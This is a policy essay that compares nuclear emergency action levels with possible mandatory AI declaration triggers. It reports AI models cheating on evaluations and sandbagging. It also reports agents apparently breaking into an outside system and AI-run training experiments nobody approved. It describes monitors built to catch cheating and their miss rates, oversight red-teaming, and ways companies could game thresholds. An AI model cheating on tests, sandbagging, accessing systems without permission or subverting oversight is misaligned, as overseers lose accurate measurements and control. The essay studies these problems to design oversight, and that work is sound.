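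*Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, a marked-up draft on the NRC's page of the same name, removes the approval step from the rule. Plants would make all changes under 50.54(q) themselves and keep records for inspectors, but a new emergency action level (EAL) scheme would still need approval.

### Ten to twelve hours every two years

NRC's *Emergency Action Level and Emergency Plan Changes* (2026) sets out the inspection procedure in force since 1 July 2026. Every two years, an inspector reviews all changes to a plant's EALs and basis document that the plant has not already submitted for approval. For the rest of the emergency plan, the inspector looks at a sample. The procedure allots 10 to 12 hours for the whole inspection.

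The inspector reads the plant's reasons for deciding that it didn't need approval, which must be more than a "yes" or "no". The inspector also checks the plant's internal problem reports for trouble with EAL instruments and confirms that the plant offered state and county authorities their annual review of the thresholds. NRC warns that an inspection without findings does not mean it has approved the changes.

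Inspectors can do this so quickly because they can compare the changes with an approved scheme. But an error a plant makes just after one inspection may last two years, until the next, or longer if the inspector misses it. At the Ginna plant in New York State, the owner changed EALs between 1996 and 2001 without the required approval. The NRC did not cite the owner for this until April 2008.

The Union of Concerned Scientists lists nine plants that had problems with EALs between 2004 and 2014, and calls the list abridged. At Perry, in Ohio, staff spent 2 hours 40 minutes on a radiation assessment that should have taken 15 minutes. At River Bend, in Louisiana, earthquake monitors were out of service for long periods, and staff had not arranged an adequate substitute for the EALs that depended on them. The group especially criticises plants for failing to learn from one another, because Prairie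 Island and Crystal River had out-of-range thresholds after the NRC had penalised Kewaunee for the same fault.

That criticism seems fair. The list also records faults found before anyone needed the thresholds in a serious accident, and outsiders can read it because the NRC publishes its findings.

### How serious is a faulty EAL?

The NRC grades inspection findings by colour. Green means very low safety significance, White low to moderate, and Yellow substantial. When a threshold fails to produce a timely and accurate declaration, the grade depends on the emergency class and whether the plant's other EALs would have made up for the fault. The table is based on the 2012 edition of NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process*, which the agency has since revised.

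| Effect of the faulty EAL | General Emergency | Site Area Emergency | Alert or Unusual Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant would not declare the event | Yellow | White | Green |
| Other EALs would produce a late or otherwise degraded declaration | White | Green | Green |
| Other EALs would produce an accurate declaration on time | Green | No finding | No finding |

Other EALs count only if they were in the approved scheme before anyone found the fault and they work quickly enough. If the threshold on a radiation monitor is wrong, a falling water level can still warn operators in time, because the level drops before the core is damaged. A radiation monitor is a less satisfactory backup for a faulty water-level threshold, because it would respond only after the damage had begun.

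A threshold that makes a plant declare too high a class gets a White finding if the error would lead to unnecessary protective action for the public, and a Green finding if it would only cause an unnecessary declaration. This is consistent with the NRC giving the errors at Vogtle and Calvert Cliffs the same rating.

A White finding brings extra inspections. The NRC can also impose fines for some violations of the rules on changes, but it doesn't always do so. In 2007, the Summer plant in South Carolina had weakened its emergency plan by improperly revising its EALs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC waived the usual $130,000 fine.

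### The mistake at Ginna

Exelon, which owned the Ginna nuclear plant in 2016, revised the table that operators use to judge the state of the three barriers around the fuel. The revision accidentally introduced a wrong threshold for a potential loss of the containment. In September 2016, the NRC issued a White finding because the error could have delayed the declaration of a General Emergency or prevented the declaration of a Site Area Emergency.

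Under the barrier rules, one wrong entry could affect two classes. For example, operators might rely on that entry and fail to recognise that the containment was in danger.

| Actual state of the barriers | Correct class | Class without the containment warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cladding and coolant system lost, containment potentially lost | General Emergency | Site Area Emergency |
| Coolant system lost, containment potentially lost | Site Area Emergency | Alert |

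In the first case, the plant could still have declared the right class from other indications, but late. In the second, it might never have done so. Under the 2012 grading table, either fault alone is White.

Change control depends on people knowing what they have changed. Exelon didn't intend to change the threshold, so it could hardly have assessed whether the new one reduced effectiveness. Someone can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the new table with the approved one line by line, which doesn't require much knowledge of reactors.

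NRC's *Issuance of Amendments Revising Emergency Action Level Schemes* (June 2018) approved revised schemes for Ginna and two other Exelon plants, Calvert Cliffs and Nine Mile Point, in a single action. Shared schemes save work for the regulator and the operator, but a mistake in one could affect every plant in the fleet. The 2026 inspection procedure therefore directs inspectors who find a problem at one site to check whether it affects the others.

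### One scheme for every plant

Federal rules require state and local emergency plans to base the first steps to protect the public on information from the plant. Some of those steps are automatic. For example, the NRC says some local authorities evacuate schools as a precaution whenever a plant declares a Site Area Emergency.

Such a plan works only if an emergency class means roughly the same thing every time. If one plant declared a Site Area Emergency at 100 mrem and its neighbour at 1,000, a county between them would need to know which plant was calling before it could decide what to do. Two plants facing similar events should declare the same class, even though their instruments and listed readings differ.

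AI developers have no common scheme. If AI made a company's research three times as fast, that would meet Anthropic's threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration but not OpenAI's criterion for "Critical", which requires a fivefold increase in pace. METR regards AI that speeds up researchers by more than ten times as a precursor to serious danger.

METR's and OpenAI's figures measure slightly different things, so they can't be put on a single scale. METR's compares researchers' speed with what it would be without AI help, while OpenAI's measures how quickly a company achieves a generation's worth of improvement. METR argues that a tenfold gain would require almost complete automation of engineering, because checking and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If one company sent a government official a declaration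 and another didn't, the official couldn't infer that the first was in greater danger.

### Who tests an AI model

Developers write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. In the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

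The change can be defended, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor get ahead, and the new policy added regular Risk Reports that give outsiders more to examine. NEI has also relaxed some nuclear thresholds, but it had to persuade the NRC, and each plant needs permission to adopt the new scheme. Anthropic needed nobody's permission. California's AI transparency law requires a large developer to publish a material change to its safety framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. This is similar to the nuclear reporting rule, but the developer doesn't need approval for the change.

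Outside evaluators also work on the developer's terms. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 took about two weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets access to an early version of the model |
| 5 November | It gets access to the model's written reasoning, and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 November | It gets access to a later version |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
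| 11 November | OpenAI confirms that the later version is final |
| 12 November | OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and recommends repeating the tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR had two days between the warning about the bug and the preliminary report. It also relied on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that OpenAI had shared any methods known to improve the model's performance drastically and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If the first statement had been wrong, METR could have underestimated the model's capabilities without making a mistake itself.

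The grading also depended partly on OpenAI's technology, because METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to look for cheating in 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14. It had caught 95% of known cases from other models, so if it did as well here, it missed about one. A similar monitor for sandbagging had caught 79% of artificial examples. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has the same weakness, because the company's own models make the ratings. A regulator would want at least one judge from outside the company, even though an older model from the same company isn't necessarily biased.

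OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. According to METR, both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was free to publish the parts that needed only public access. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol also required OpenAI's approval.

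The weakness is that the public might never have known about an unfavourable conclusion if OpenAI had blocked it, though none of this suggests that OpenAI suppressed anything.

### Pledges, an accord and audit bills

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the other companies. ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

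An embedded evaluator could see failed runs, discarded tests and internal models that an outsider never hears about. The closest nuclear equivalent is a resident inspector, whom the NRC appoints and pays to work at a plant. The NRC can act on what the inspector reports. An evaluator who works under a company's pledge has only the access and freedom to publish that the company agrees to, and the company could withdraw the pledge.

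On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

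Legislation could make audits compulsory. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow eightfold between audits, so an auditor would also need to check major changes as they happened.

The California bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits. Each organisation would have proposed its own plan for judging risk, so two certified developers might have met different standards. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and let people report them for misconduct. This would help a regulator exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't establish what score was too high.

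Nuclear oversight is also becoming more flexible for plants. The July 2026 inspection procedure limits the check for reduced effectiveness to the four areas that most affect risk, although emergency classification is one of them. That month, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed removing prescriptive emergency-planning language that NRC considers less important to safety. Under the proposal, all plants could choose performance-based rules, which would give them more freedom in how they achieve a required result. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

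### What an auditor would check against

An auditor needs something to compare the company's work with. At a nuclear plant, that usually exists before the inspector arrives.

| Question | Standard at a nuclear plant | Standard at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the threshold? | The last scheme the NRC approved | The company's own published framework |
| Is the number right? | A calculation from an offsite dose | No accepted calculation |
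| Does the instrument read correctly? | A source of known radioactivity | No equivalent, although an old model can show whether the test has changed |
| Did staff use the right method? | Site procedures and NRC guidance | The company's own procedures |
| Did they act in time? | The 15-minute limit | Mostly the company's own schedule |

An audit of an AI company's process could therefore answer the first question and parts of the last two. The auditor could check that the company ran the tests it promised, kept all the results, and told its leadership about the bad ones. These checks would be valuable because the mistakes at Ginna and Vogtle were clerical, and an AI company can also make clerical mistakes, such as copying a number wrongly.

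The audit would be much weaker at checking whether the test was well designed. Suppose a company limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and records this accurately. AISI's work on cybersecurity tasks suggests that a limit of 50 million could give a time horizon seven times as long. If the company's policy specifies 2.5 million, the auditor would have to report that the company had followed its policy. The auditor could report the low limit as a problem only if an outside standard set a higher minimum.

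Auditors could partly make up for this by repeating some of the measurements. If a company reported success on 40 of 100 tasks and the auditor got 60, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. AISI paid about $10 per run, so 100 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. The auditor would need access to the model and the harness, and repeating the test wouldn't show whether a success rate of 40% or 60% was dangerous.

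A government could let the industry draft the missing standard and ask for changes before endorsing it, as the NRC did with Revision 7.

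## Which AI indicators could mandate a declaration

A trigger is mandatory only if the company can't decide for itself whether an indicator has crossed the threshold. Four of the seven properties suggested by nuclear practice are essential for this reason. The other three affect how often a declaration would be mistaken or late, and a government can tolerate some weakness in them if the declaration has mild consequences. Both the list and this division are inferences.

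| Property | Test for an AI indicator | Indispensable? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and range | Someone has checked the measurement at the level of the threshold | Yes |
| Independence from the tester | A second competent team would put the result on the same side of the threshold | Yes |
| Resistance to gaming | Neither the model nor the company can cheaply move the reading without a check catching it | Yes |
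| Outside control | Someone other than the company approves the threshold and can inspect the measurement | Yes |
| Link to harm | Evidence connects the value to a consequence that people want to prevent | Only for a costly response |
| Margin for error | The threshold allows for the known errors | A wide margin is acceptable for a mild response |
| Continuity | The reading arrives while a response can still help | A deadline and a rule for missing readings can partly replace it |

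If the threshold is above the highest score a test can give, no model can meet it, so the duty to declare would never apply. If two competent testers can reach opposite conclusions, the company can hire the one who gets the lower score. A loose link between the score and harm is a less serious problem. A government can reasonably ask a company to report a score whose meaning is uncertain, because reporting takes little effort, but it would need much better evidence to stop the company's research.

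### Six indicators compared

| Indicator | Readable at the threshold? | Same answer from a second team? | Hard to game? | Outside control? | Link to harm | Timing | What it could mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, from chip and software records | Partly | Yes | Weak | Before or during training | Notification and testing |
| Time horizon | Not above 16 hours | Only with a fixed harness, budget and grading | No | Possible | Moderate | Weeks after a model changes | Notification and retesting, once a longer suite exists |
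| Share of research led by AI | Yes | Unknown | No | Not yet | Moderate | Early | Reporting only, for now |
| Measured research acceleration | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | Not yet | Strong | Late | A halt in principle, but outside review for now |
| Controlled uplift trials | Yes | Yes, with enough participants | Mostly | Yes | Strong for the tasks tested | Months late | Nothing alone, but useful for setting thresholds |
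| Unauthorised access to outside systems | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Yes | Direct | Late | A declaration now |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. For ordinary language models, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer knows both figures before training starts, and an auditor can check the total against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Nobody has to write instructions or grade answers, and a model can't lower the figure by underperforming.

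The EU presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommends it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

One reason is that developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. If that rate had held for the 26 months from August 2024, when the Act came into force, to October 2026, efficiency would have risen about 55-fold. A developer could then have matched an older model trained at the threshold using about 1.8×10²³ operations. The true gain may be much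 smaller, because some software improvements work well only at large scale. Still, a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered.

Training compute also doesn't reflect anything that happens after training. AISI made models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks seven times as long by giving the models more tokens, without further training.

*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a much stronger use of compute, an international agreement that would ban training above a threshold. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms, which would otherwise undermine the threshold. If catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would also have to monitor how people used them, including for AI research. A training threshold can't show whether an existing model has started to run a laboratory's experiments.

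For a declaration, compute is best used to decide when a company must test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does something similar, including training compute among the measures that can prompt lighter evaluations between full ones.

### Measures of AI research

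Time horizon currently fails two of the indispensable tests. METR's suite doesn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's result ranged from about 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. Adding longer tasks would extend the suite's range. Cheating is harder to solve, but a law could treat a result spoiled by cheating as a missing reading, so that the company wouldn't benefit from the cheating.

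The share of research led by AI is easier to interpret but harder to trust, because Anthropic decides what "leads" means and uses its own models to make the ratings. No outside team appears to have repeated the ratings. A company close to a legal threshold could stay below it by assigning a researcher to each project and reporting that the researcher led it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research spending goes on capital. Outsiders could probably check spending more easily than they could check leadership, because companies already keep accounts for auditors. But spending on chips also rises when a company simply trains a larger model.

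*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values at which its published research measures would trigger limits. The two companies know the most about these measures, so without their proposals a regulator would have little to start from.

Measured acceleration has the closest link to the feared outcome, but a rule that requires sustained acceleration will inevitably trigger late. OpenAI's "Critical" criterion requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace would bring before meeting it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this criterion and OpenAI's other one, a superhuman research agent, both come too late. That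 seems right for a warning, but a confirmed acceleration could still justify stopping work that a company had continued after earlier warnings.

Controlled uplift trials measure what people achieve with a model, but they take months and many participants. A trial to test whether a model doubled novices' success rate from 5% to 10% would need about 435 people in each group, given the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had 153 in total. By the time such a trial finished, the company might have replaced the model. The results would be more useful for deciding what score on a quicker test should count as dangerous than for mandating a declaration.

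### Events

An event trigger applies when a specific event occurs, such as an AI agent entering an outside computer system without permission. Investigators can usually establish this from access records, and the affected organisation has its own records. The company can't change whether the event happened by choosing a different evaluation harness.

By the time an agent breaks into another organisation, the model already has the ability and the company has already failed to contain it. OpenAI took nine days to find that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

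Some laws add further delay by requiring harm to occur first. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that California's law counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may discover the theft at once, but the harm may occur months later in another country, where the developer can't see it. One exception to California's harm requirement is when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. The EU's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires harm to have occurred.

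Gomez and colleagues propose a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI contribute to the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control? |
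| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require cooperation between countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that others may share? |

A "yes" to the third question leads to escalation even without proof of harm. The researchers took this idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country has to report even a single case of smallpox. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no international response. Ten incidents are too few to estimate an error rate, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The framework concerns cooperation between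 governments, not a company's duty to declare, although the third question would serve both purposes.

Automated AI research may not produce a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for harm that continues without a clear beginning, such as psychological harm among chatbot users. They suggest that regulators watch for abnormal changes in its rate, as banks do with losses from fraud. Their idea could be extended to automated research. For example, a company might have to report when the share of research led by AI rose by more than 10 percentage points in three months. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that Anthropic's figure rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, an average of about 15 points per three months. But someone would first have to establish a normal rate of increase, and the company would have to define AI-led research the same way throughout.

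### False alarms

Suppose a test wrongly puts a safe model over the threshold 5% of the time, and regulators see 20 tests of safe models in a year. If the errors are independent,

chance of at least one false declaration = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Requiring two independent indicators to agree reduces the false-positive rate to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, per model, and the chance of a false declaration during the year to about 5%. But if each indicator detects 90% of dangerous models, both will detect only 81% of them, so the share missed almost doubles, from 10% to 19%.

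The two indicators may also share errors, for example because they use the same harness. The third row of the table shows the results if a fifth of each indicator's errors also affect the other. The last column shows the results if one test in 100 involves a model that is dangerous.

| Rule | False positives per safe model | At least one false declaration in 20 tests | Dangerous models detected | Declarations that are correct |
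|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 5% | 64% | 90% | 15% |
| Both of two independent indicators | 0.25% | 5% | 81% | 77% |
| Both, with a fifth of errors shared | 1.2% | 21% | 83% | 42% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 9.75% | 87% | 99% | 9% |

Because there are 99 safe models for every dangerous one, most declarations based on a single indicator would be wrong, even though the indicator is right about 95% of safe models.

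Whether 15% is good enough depends on the response. If missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as a needless notification, notifying is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 5%. All four rules meet that standard. A government that mainly wanted early notice might act on either indicator alone, although it would then receive about two false notifications a year and officials might start to ignore them.

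If a needless halt would be as bad as missing a dangerous model, a compulsory halt is justified only when the chance of danger is above 50%. Only the two independent indicators meet that standard. If they share a fifth of their errors, the chance of danger falls to 42%, which is too low. A legislator who required two tests would therefore have to make sure that they could go wrong for different reasons.

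These costs and error rates are invented. Nobody has measured how often a time-horizon test gives a false positive for dangerous research ability, because nobody knows which models have it. But a single noisy score can justify a call to a regulator, a retest or closer supervision, all of which require much less certainty than a halt.

### Published proposals

The 2024 proposals describe the purpose of triggers but mostly don't specify their values. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government prepare response plans, identify triggers for activating them and place resident inspectors in AI companies. In one of its scenarios, an AI model makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and preliminary estimates for its successor show a tenfold increase. The company keeps using the new model because it fears that a less cautious competitor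 will overtake it if it stops.

Koessler and colleagues suggested working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. A regulator might say that AI must not raise the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Experts would then estimate which capabilities would breach that limit and use those estimates to set capability thresholds. Nuclear emergency planners derive a monitor reading from an offsite dose in a similar way. But Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions on their own, and recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds.

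Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gave one of the clearest early definitions of a tripwire for automated research. The tripwire is AI that can either do all the tasks of a leading company's main research teams, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost, or make progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

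Karnofsky paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could practically run. A model that passed it might still lack the dangerous ability, but no harder practical test would remain, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility of danger. Evaluators could use easier tests until a model passed them, because a model that failed an easy test would almost certainly fail the limit eval. This would help with the problem of range if someone had prepared the limit eval in time.

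Zhang and colleagues place capability thresholds in the first two of the four phases in China's emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They compare this preparation to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. In their scheme, a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, whereas a nuclear declaration brings in people outside the plant. They recommend that Chinese regulators require catastrophic-risk evaluations and written safety policies from leading developers.

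Several proposals from 2026 deal directly with automated AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommend standard reports to governments on AI's share of research and the pace of progress. They also want governments to develop ways to pause specific AI research workloads. They don't specify the threshold, and they say in a note that it is "tricky" to define an intelligence explosion precisely.

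In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposed a two-part approach for use if slowing down becomes necessary. The government would set a threshold at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and companies that exceeded it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing benefits. The paper treats it as uncertain whether the benefits of this approach would outweigh the drawbacks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

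OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a federal framework, reports early signs that AI is accelerating its own development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework relies on evaluation methods and measures of self-improvement that don't yet exist.

The LessWrong post, also published as *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, makes the most specific proposal. It would halt development when a model's 50% time horizon on METR's measure passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two working months are about 333 hours, or 21 times the top of METR's reliable range, so nobody can currently apply this rule. Having an independent body decide is sound, and the two-month threshold can serve as an example.

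### A two-level trigger

The trigger below has a limit of two working months. It is an illustration that combines nuclear practice with the AI measurements, and nobody has proposed it in this form. The numbers of days are invented.

| | Level 1: Notice | Level 2: Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 50% time horizon on AI research tasks, or an agent's unauthorised access to an outside system | Time horizon on two separately written sets of research tasks, plus company records of AI agents starting training experiments that nobody has approved |
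| Threshold | 76 hours, or one confirmed access | 145 hours on both sets, plus unapproved experiments on seven days in any month |
| Margin | 333 hours divided by 2.3 for statistical error and 1.9 for growth between quarterly tests | 333 hours divided by 2.3 |
| Validity check | Outside reviewers examine suspicious attempts and faulty tasks. The harness and budget are fixed, and the score must have stopped rising with the budget | The same checks. A second laboratory runs one set of tasks, and an auditor checks the approval records |
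| Missing reading | Declare if there is no valid result within 30 days of training a model with four times the compute of the last one tested | Declare if the result is still missing after another 30 days and the records show enough unapproved experiments |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the result or discovery | 24 hours after both indicators meet their thresholds |
| Response | Notify the regulator, admit outside evaluators and retest within 30 days | Stop all AI-run training experiments until the regulator agrees that they can resume |

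Suppose a company finishes training a much larger model on 1 March. It has until 31 March to produce a valid result. If a test on 20 March gives a time horizon of 90 hours, the company must declare a Notice by 21 March. A retest in April gives 150 hours on one set of tasks and 110 on the other. The company stays at Notice because only one result is above 145 hours.

If the model instead cheats on so many tasks that no valid result exists by 31 March, the company still has to declare a Notice. It remains at that level in May if people have approved its experiments, because a missing score alone doesn't lead to an Emergency. This follows the nuclear rule for a cold reactor with no water-level reading.

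The two indicators for an Emergency measure different things, so they should rarely fail for the same reason. A flawed set of tasks might overstate a model's ability, but it wouldn't create false records of unapproved experiments. The records also show whether the company is using the ability in a way that removes human control.

No existing suite can measure a horizon of 76 hours. If the best models had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling it every four months, they would reach 76 hours around December 2026, 145 hours around April 2027 and 333 hours around September 2027. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound, so they could reach these horizons sooner. A government could require declarations for unauthorised access immediately, and require companies to report large increases in training compute. It should add the time horizon, and the rule for missing results, only when a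 longer suite exists. If it added them sooner, every company with a leading model would have to declare a Notice for missing a result that none of them could obtain.

### Would these standards delay action?

If a duty to declare has to wait for a tested instrument, the danger could arrive first. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. Under their central estimates, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After a year, a doubling would take about a month and a half. If a company tested every three months, software quality would then double more than twice between tests, compared with less than once at the start.

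The calculation ignores possible shortages of computing power and data. For two of the three research areas behind it, the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down rather than speed up. The calculation is still a good reason to link testing to changes in the model or the pace of research, as well as to a fixed schedule.

The objection is also a reason to start with the lower level. It is much weaker against a government that uses imperfect indicators for notification and retesting than against one that requires nothing until it has a perfect measurement. Nuclear plants have operated for decades with schemes that turned out to contain serious errors. Inspectors could correct the errors because the schemes were already in place and someone had written down how each number was supposed to work.

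An early threshold could hold back useful work if it triggers a ban. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They were divided over "red lines", thresholds that should set off a major response. One thought a near-term threshold for automated research might turn out to be unimportant once AI passed it, in which case a ban would have prevented useful progress. Five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds. The 25 were not a random sample, and most of the 182 people invited didn't take part, but their concern supports requiring a report rather than a ban at the first threshold.

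### Do bright lines invite gaming?

One of the researchers told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a company could train a model just below a compute threshold, or improve its safeguards against the cheating it detects without making the model more honest.

Companies can also game vague standards. If a company has to decide whether a risk is "unacceptable", it can choose favourable assumptions, and outsiders may find it harder to prove that it did. Zhang and colleagues cite a warning from METR's policy director that abandoning clear thresholds could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting.

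The best protection is to choose an indicator that a company can most easily avoid triggering by removing the danger. A company that wants to avoid the Emergency level could have its staff review every training experiment, which would be the law's purpose. Staff might approve experiments without reading them, so an auditor would have to test the reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a suitable method, oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research and checks whether normal oversight catches the attempt. If reviewers approved most of the sabotaged experiments, the regulator could count their other approvals as missing.

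A company can lower a model's time-horizon score through poor elicitation without making the model less capable. The trigger therefore specifies the harness, requires a large enough budget and uses a second laboratory before a costly response.

### What about judgment?

Nuclear emergency schemes also rely on judgment, so we can't reasonably expect an AI trigger to work without it. Like a Shift Manager, an AI company should be able to declare either level on its own judgment, for example if staff see a model behaving dangerously in a way that no test covers.

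The discretion not to declare needs tighter limits. At a nuclear plant, operators can reject a reading only if it is faulty. An AI law could similarly let outside reviewers reject a score only for reasons listed in advance, such as faulty tasks or a mistake in the analysis. The company could present evidence to the reviewers, but it would have to keep its declaration in effect until they decided.
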